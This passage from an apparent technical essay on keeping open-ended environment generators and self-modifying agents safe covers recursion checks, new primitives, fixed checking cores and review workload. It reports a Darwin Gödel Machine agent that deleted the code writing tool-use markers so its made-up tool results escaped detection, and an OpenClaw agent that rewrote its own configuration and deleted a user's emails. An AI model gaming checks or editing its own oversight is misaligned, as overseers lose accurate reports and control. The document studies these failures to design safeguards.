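Naming a combination can also change what the generator tends to produce, even though it doesn't change what it can express. Suppose a generator picks each command at random from ten. The chance that it produces a particular sequence of five commands at any given point is 1 in 100,000. Once the library names that sequence, the generator has eleven commands to choose from, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11. Every other sequence of five old commands becomes 38% less likely. DreamCoder's dreams shifted in a similar way. These random drawings were mostly simple line segments at first, but after 20 cycles they combined learned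 shapes into elaborate patterns.

A language model doesn't pick commands evenly and may ignore the library, so the shift could be much smaller. It could also reinforce itself. If levels that reward pushing pass the checker and score well for learnability, they will make up more of the programs from which the system learns. The push then becomes a common fragment and gets a name, which makes it even easier to write. Counting how often each name appears in admitted levels would help the designer notice this early.

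### Definitions that refer to themselves

The proof fails for a recursive definition such as `row = plank(1), row`. Each expansion adds another `plank(1)` but leaves `row` at the end, so repeated expansion never produces a file without the name.

Recursion with a stopping condition can be harmless. The definition below builds n planks and stops:

`span(n) = if n = 0 then nothing else plank(1), span(n - 1)`

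Other definitions are much harder to judge. Suppose `walk(n)` places a plank and stops if n is 1. Otherwise it continues with n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. Nobody has proved that it stops for every positive whole number, although it has for every number anyone has tried. Adding unrestricted recursion to a language that has tests and numbers without an upper limit can make it Turing complete. Even if every file finished before recursion was added, no checker could then decide for every file whether it will finish.

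A checker that only forbids a definition from using its own name will miss some recursion. Two definitions can call each other, or a definition can receive itself as an argument. With `self(f) = f(f)`, the expression `self(self)` expands to `self(self)` forever, even though the body of `self` doesn't contain the name `self`. The second condition in the proof excludes this. Felleisen shows that types can exclude it too. The rules of his typed language reject a function applied to itself, so he has to add a recursion operator separately.

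Sometimes the base language already includes recursion. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder a recursion operator and a few primitives from the 1959 version of Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 introductory programming problems and rebuilt much of the standard set of functions for handling lists. The new names added nothing to what the base language could express, but that language already allowed programs that never stop. The same is true of Voyager's JavaScript. A sandbox still works in such cases, whatever names the library adds.

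### Checking what the names stand for

The most direct remedy is to expand each file fully and apply every check to the result. `f7(bystander)` turns back into `at(bystander, water)`, and the old text search finds it. The designer can then run the expanded file instead of the original, so that only the generator uses library names. The designer also doesn't have to approve each name, which would be a lot of work with LILO because it rebuilds its whole library in every round.

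Expansion can take a lot of memory, as `row20` shows, so the checker should calculate the expanded size first. This is fast because each definition needs measuring only once. For `row20`, 20 small sums are enough to count the million planks. The checker can work out which primitives each name uses in the same way. Checks that depend on layout, such as whether any gap is too wide to jump, may still need the full expansion. The expanded file can also have any problem that an ordinary file can, including a harmful incentive built from permitted parts.

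Engine limits on the number of objects, memory use and running time stop both doubling and endless recursion, however the source text is written. The limits must apply to what the engine builds rather than to the number of commands in the file. But they also exclude large environments that the designer would want, and they may stop a bad one only after it has used all the objects, memory or time allowed.

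A checker can easily enforce a ban on recursion by reading the definitions in order and rejecting any that uses a name not yet defined. It also has to reject definitions passed as arguments. The ban limits branching structures the most. A `repeat` command can replace recursion in a straight row of planks, but a bridge that forks, with each branch forking again, would need a separate definition for every depth.

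A designer who wants to keep such structures can allow recursion with a termination measure, which is a whole number that gets smaller with every call and can't fall below zero. For `span(n)`, the measure is n. The generator must supply the measure, and the checker must confirm that it always falls. This rule rejects some definitions that always finish, because the generator can't find a measure or the checker can't verify it. `walk` would fail for this reason, even if it turns out to stop for every number.

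A termination measure doesn't limit size either. Suppose `fork(0)` is one plank and `fork(n)` is `fork(n - 1), fork(n - 1)` for larger n. The measure falls at every call, so the definition passes the termination check, but `fork(20)` builds 1,048,576 planks. The designer still needs the size calculation or the engine's cap.

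## When the system adds primitives or changes its own checker

A checker can always expand `row20` into planks, but it can't expand `wind(direction, strength)`, a new engine function that blows objects sideways, because no combination of planks and gaps has that effect. The proof that new names leave the expressible set unchanged doesn't cover such a function, and expanding each file before checking it no longer helps. The same problem arises when a system imports a simulator, lets a language model decide whether a statement is true, accepts goals in ordinary language or edits its own checker.

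### Which guarantee each addition breaks

| Addition | Example on the bridge | Guarantee that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New engine function | `wind` blows the bystander into the river | A contact monitor catches every push |
| Imported simulator | A water simulator loads its settings from a file | Generated code can't read files |
| Predicate judged by a language model | The robot must make `tidy(bridge)` true | A checker can work out which states earn reward |
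| Goal in free language | "Clear the way for the next robot" | Types keep the bystander out of the goal |
| Edited checker | The system drops a slow test | Every admitted environment has passed all the designer's tests |

The contact monitor checks whether one robot touched another just before the second left the bridge. That was enough when contact was the only way to move a body. If the robot can switch on the wind, it can clear the bridge without touching anyone, and the monitor won't detect it. A rule that withholds reward while the bystander is in the water would still work, because it doesn't depend on how the bystander got there. But it would miss a later function that lets the robot freeze the bystander in place. Rules about outcomes handle new mechanisms better than rules about causes do, but they don't cover new kinds of harm.

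An imported simulator brings in many functions at once, and some may share a name with an old function but behave differently. For example, if the new `touching` function counts objects a centimetre apart as touching, an approved reward function that calls it will give rewards at different moments, even though nobody has changed the reward function's text.

The predicate `tidy(bridge)` passes a type check because it takes a Place and produces a Goal. The language model that evaluates it may rate the bridge as tidier once the bystander is gone. A checker could query the model about every reachable state in a small world, but the model might give a different answer the next time. Updating the model could also change the reward in every archived environment that uses the predicate.

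A goal written in natural language has no types to check. A search for the word "bystander" in "Clear the way for the next robot" finds nothing, even though the goal could affect bystanders. A second language model could flag the goal, but the designer would then be relying on another fallible model instead of a rule.

### Agents that invent goals in language

An *autotelic* agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces one called IMAGINE. It controls a hand in a flat world, where it can move, grasp objects and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each attempt, a scripted partner describes what the agent achieved, using sentences from a grammar with 256 achievable goals.

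IMAGINE creates new goals by swapping words. If the partner has used both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the program treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". It can also produce "grow red lamp", which is impossible in this world.

These sentences contain only old words, and the paper lists all the goals the method can generate. The reward is harder to predict. A neural network trained on the partner's descriptions judges whether a scene satisfies a goal, and it has to generalise from other goals when the partner has never described the one in question. If the network wrongly accepted a lamp with water beside it as a lamp that had grown, the agent would learn to water lamps. An invented goal can also affect the starting state, because the partner supplies the objects the goal needs, though only from the world's 32 object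 types.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the partner with ChatGPT. Its agent, LMA3, works in a text-based kitchen and has 25 steps per attempt. After each attempt, ChatGPT lists up to ten goals that the agent reached, whether or not it was pursuing them. ChatGPT later proposes harder goals by combining two to four earlier ones, and judges whether the agent has succeeded. The goals can be as specific as slicing a yellow potato or as vague as hiding an object.

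The kitchen never changes. The agent has 143 possible actions, of which 30 to 50 are available at any moment, so there are at most about 3 × 10^42 sequences of 25 actions. Every goal that ChatGPT invents can reward only some of these sequences. If the designer has established that the kitchen contains no people, no invented goal can add a person. But the designer can't know in advance which sequences will earn reward. If the kitchen had a second cook, "hide an object" could reward the agent for hiding that cook's knife.

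ChatGPT's mistakes can also enter the training data. When ChatGPT reports that the agent reached a goal, the system stores the attempt with a positive reward at that step. The same model later judges attempts at that goal, so it may repeat the mistake instead of catching it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with a single Python program built around a language model. In each round, an agent from the archive examines its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent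 solved 50% of a set of software-repair tasks, compared with 20% for the initial agent.

In another experiment, the system removed the evidence that a checker relied on. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents, because agents that could see it exploited the score more often.

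One agent still reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite an instruction not to change the markers that the detector looked for, it had removed the code that wrote them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer find them. The best agent that didn't use this shortcut scored 1.67. Because the shortcut worked without any change to the detector, a designer who locks a checker also has to lock the code that supplies its data.

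The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the program that each agent can edit. One of their tasks is close to environment generation, since the agent writes reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The median test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 for a reward based directly on the height measure. The agents could write any reward, but they couldn't change how the evaluator measured the trained robot.

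Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the agents change the rule that chooses which agents to modify next. Starting from random choice, the agents wrote more elaborate rules and reached an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for a fixed, human-designed rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so keeping this rule fixed doesn't seem to have lowered performance much. *Predict Before You Modify* (October 2026), a follow-up, keeps the fixed rule.

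Other systems change while they are running. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task, and Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching (replacing parts of a program in memory as it runs). Checking the source files before the program starts would miss both changes.

OMNI-EPIC comes closest to free extension among environment generators, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that OMNI-EPIC doesn't rewrite the machinery it uses to improve. OMNI-EPIC's developers plan to let it install and modify simulators, which would allow it to change the physics.

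| System | Could change | Could not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMAGINE | Its goals and the network that judges them | The world's rules and types of object, the partner's grammar |
| LMA3 | Its goals, which a language model judges | The kitchen, the 143 actions, the language model |
| OMNI-EPIC | Each environment's objects, reward and success test | The simulator, the robot, the procedure for generating tasks |
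| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The language model, the benchmark, the archive rules, the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow, and the procedure for proposing changes | The language model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

### Whether early approval stays valid

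In the 2026 revision of their paper, Sheth and colleagues argue that guidance suited to an early stage may stop working as an open-ended system and its environment change. Even if one output stays within their threshold for expected harm, a later one may exceed it. In the bridge example, a designer who approves every level in the first week has learned little about the levels with wind that appear in the tenth week.

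This has reportedly happened with OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. In one case, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In another, its working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting, and it began deleting a user's emails.

These cases show that an early instruction can stop working, but not that every open-ended system will become dangerous. Novelty makes later output harder to predict, but the risk of harm depends on what the additions can affect. A generator could produce new arrangements of planks forever without endangering a bystander.

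One reply to Sheth and colleagues is that a small fixed core can check every addition, however much the rest of the system changes. Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, already work this way. In Lean, for example, a person or a language model can search for a proof by any method, and a small program called the kernel then checks the result against fixed rules. A bug in the search can't get an invalid proof accepted as long as the kernel is correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar design for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a part that can't be modified could evaluate and halt the rest.

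Proof assistants also show the limits of this reply. The kernel can expand a new definition into old terms, but it has to accept a new axiom without proof. If the axiom contradicts the others, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, but a person has to judge whether they are reasonable. `wind` is like an axiom because a fixed core could list every environment that uses it but could not determine whether the designer should have allowed it.

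For the bridge, the core could enforce these rules:

- Generated code has no access to files or the network.
- An environment contains at most 200 objects.
- The robot earns nothing while a Body is in the water.
- The engine runs only functions on the approved list.

The core can control file access, count the objects, measure their positions and assign the reward itself, without predicting what a program will do. It must take these measurements without relying on code that the generator can edit. Otherwise, the generator could remove the evidence, as the coding agent removed the markers.

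The rules don't cover new state variables such as temperature, so a function that freezes the bystander would pass. They also depend on how objects are classified. The core can require every new kind of object to be either a Body or a Crate, but it can't check whether a jointed stack of boxes represents a person. Deception is even harder to check, because it depends on what one agent leads another to believe.

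The designer could add a language model to the core to judge such cases. Freezing the model would keep updates from changing its answers, but a generator that learns from those answers could still find cases the model misjudges. With a fixed core, Sheth and colleagues' argument therefore no longer applies to host access, size limits or outcomes the core can measure itself, but it still applies to harms that nobody has defined in terms the core can check.

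### An admission procedure for additions

Suppose the generator proposes `wind`. The designer could require six steps before using it in training.

1. **Declare types and effects.** The generator lists the function's inputs and outputs, the state it reads and changes, and any files or network addresses it needs. The declaration shows that `wind` can move a Body, so the designer limits it to Crates.
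2. **Test in isolation.** The host runs the function in a sandbox with learning switched off and gives it access only to what it declared. It tests the function alone, then with each existing primitive. Wind that moves only crates looks harmless until a test places a crate upwind of the bystander.
3. **Re-check the archive.** The host reruns old environments on the new engine to find any that now behave differently. It tests a changed checker on stored environments with known verdicts, including bad ones that earlier checkers admitted.
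4. **Record versions.** Each environment's record names the engine, library, checker and any language model that judges it. Each agent's record names the environments in which it trained.
5. **Require outside approval.** A person, or a program that the generator can't edit, approves the addition. A person always decides on changes to the checker, and the approval list stays outside the generator's reach.
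6. **Allow removal.** The designer can withdraw `wind` and disable every library name and environment that uses it. This doesn't erase what agents have learned, so the designer also keeps copies of the agents from before the addition.

Testing is the least reliable step when the addition changes the procedure that produces further changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had evolved on other tasks at grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The agents scored 0 at first. After 50 rounds with their improvement procedures held fixed, their best descendants scored a median of 0.63, while descendants of the original agent still scored 0. An admission test that measured only initial scores would have found no difference between the evolved agents and the original. The designer should therefore run a proposed change for many rounds in the sandbox and examine what it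 produces.

The procedure must also be enforced while the system is running. Otherwise, an agent like Live-SWE-Agent could create a tool halfway through a task and use it before anyone had reviewed it.

### How the review load grows

Testing each new primitive with every existing one takes longer as the language grows. Adding m primitives to a language that starts with n creates mn + m(m − 1)/2 new pairs. The table assumes 20 original primitives and ten minutes of a reviewer's time per pair. The last column assumes that the declared effects let the reviewer test only five pairs for each addition.

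| Additions | New pairs | Hours to review all pairs | Hours to review five pairs per addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 245 | 41 | 8 |
| 100 | 6,950 | 1,158 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 519,500 | 86,583 | 833 |

One person would need about 43 years of full-time work to review every pair for 1,000 additions, but about five months to review five pairs per addition, so accurate declarations are worth a lot of effort. However, a harmful effect may need three primitives, and 100 additions create about 280,000 new groups of three, too many for a reviewer to check.

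The documented systems give a rough idea of how quickly new code would need review. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks. Reviewing each agent's code for an hour would occupy one person full-time, not counting tests of how the changes interact. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw's public registry reached more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of the agent's launch, or about 90 a day. Reviewing each skill for half an hour would take six people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

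Sheth and colleagues propose using lightweight monitors to screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. This saves time, but a person will never see a harmful addition that the first monitor doesn't flag. Mistakes also accumulate. If each admitted addition independently has a 1% chance of being bad, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 is bad. The procedure therefore has to allow additions to be removed after they are admitted.

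### When review ends useful open-endedness

A designer could avoid most of this work by admitting only additions that can be written out in the old language. The system might still be open-ended for a long time, as AlphaGo was for human observers within the fixed rules of Go. But the set of environments it can express would stop growing, and its agents might eventually learn all they can from them. The Hyperagents system stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say its fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

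If review is slow, the system can keep growing but spend much of its time waiting. Suppose each new primitive gives the agent useful new problems for one month, but reviewers approve only one every three months. The agent would learn little during the other two months. Over several years, the process might still meet the formal definition of open-endedness, but it would move at the pace of ordinary software development, with people deciding when each new feature arrives. It would no longer be open-ended in a useful sense for a designer who wanted a system that keeps finding new problems without waiting for people.

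Faster review doesn't help if the approved additions don't improve the agent's training. The designer can test this with an ablation, comparing agents trained with the current vocabulary to agents trained with last year's. If both do equally well on a broad set of unseen tasks, the year's additions have probably made more work for reviewers without improving the training.

Dropping review can let new primitives arrive faster than the reviewer can learn how they behave. Hughes and colleagues define open-ended output as both novel and learnable, so the system would then no longer be open-ended for that reviewer, even if the agent inside it is still learning. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much may change from one artifact to the next. For the bridge, the designer could admit each new primitive only once the reviewer can predict how the previous one behaves with the others.
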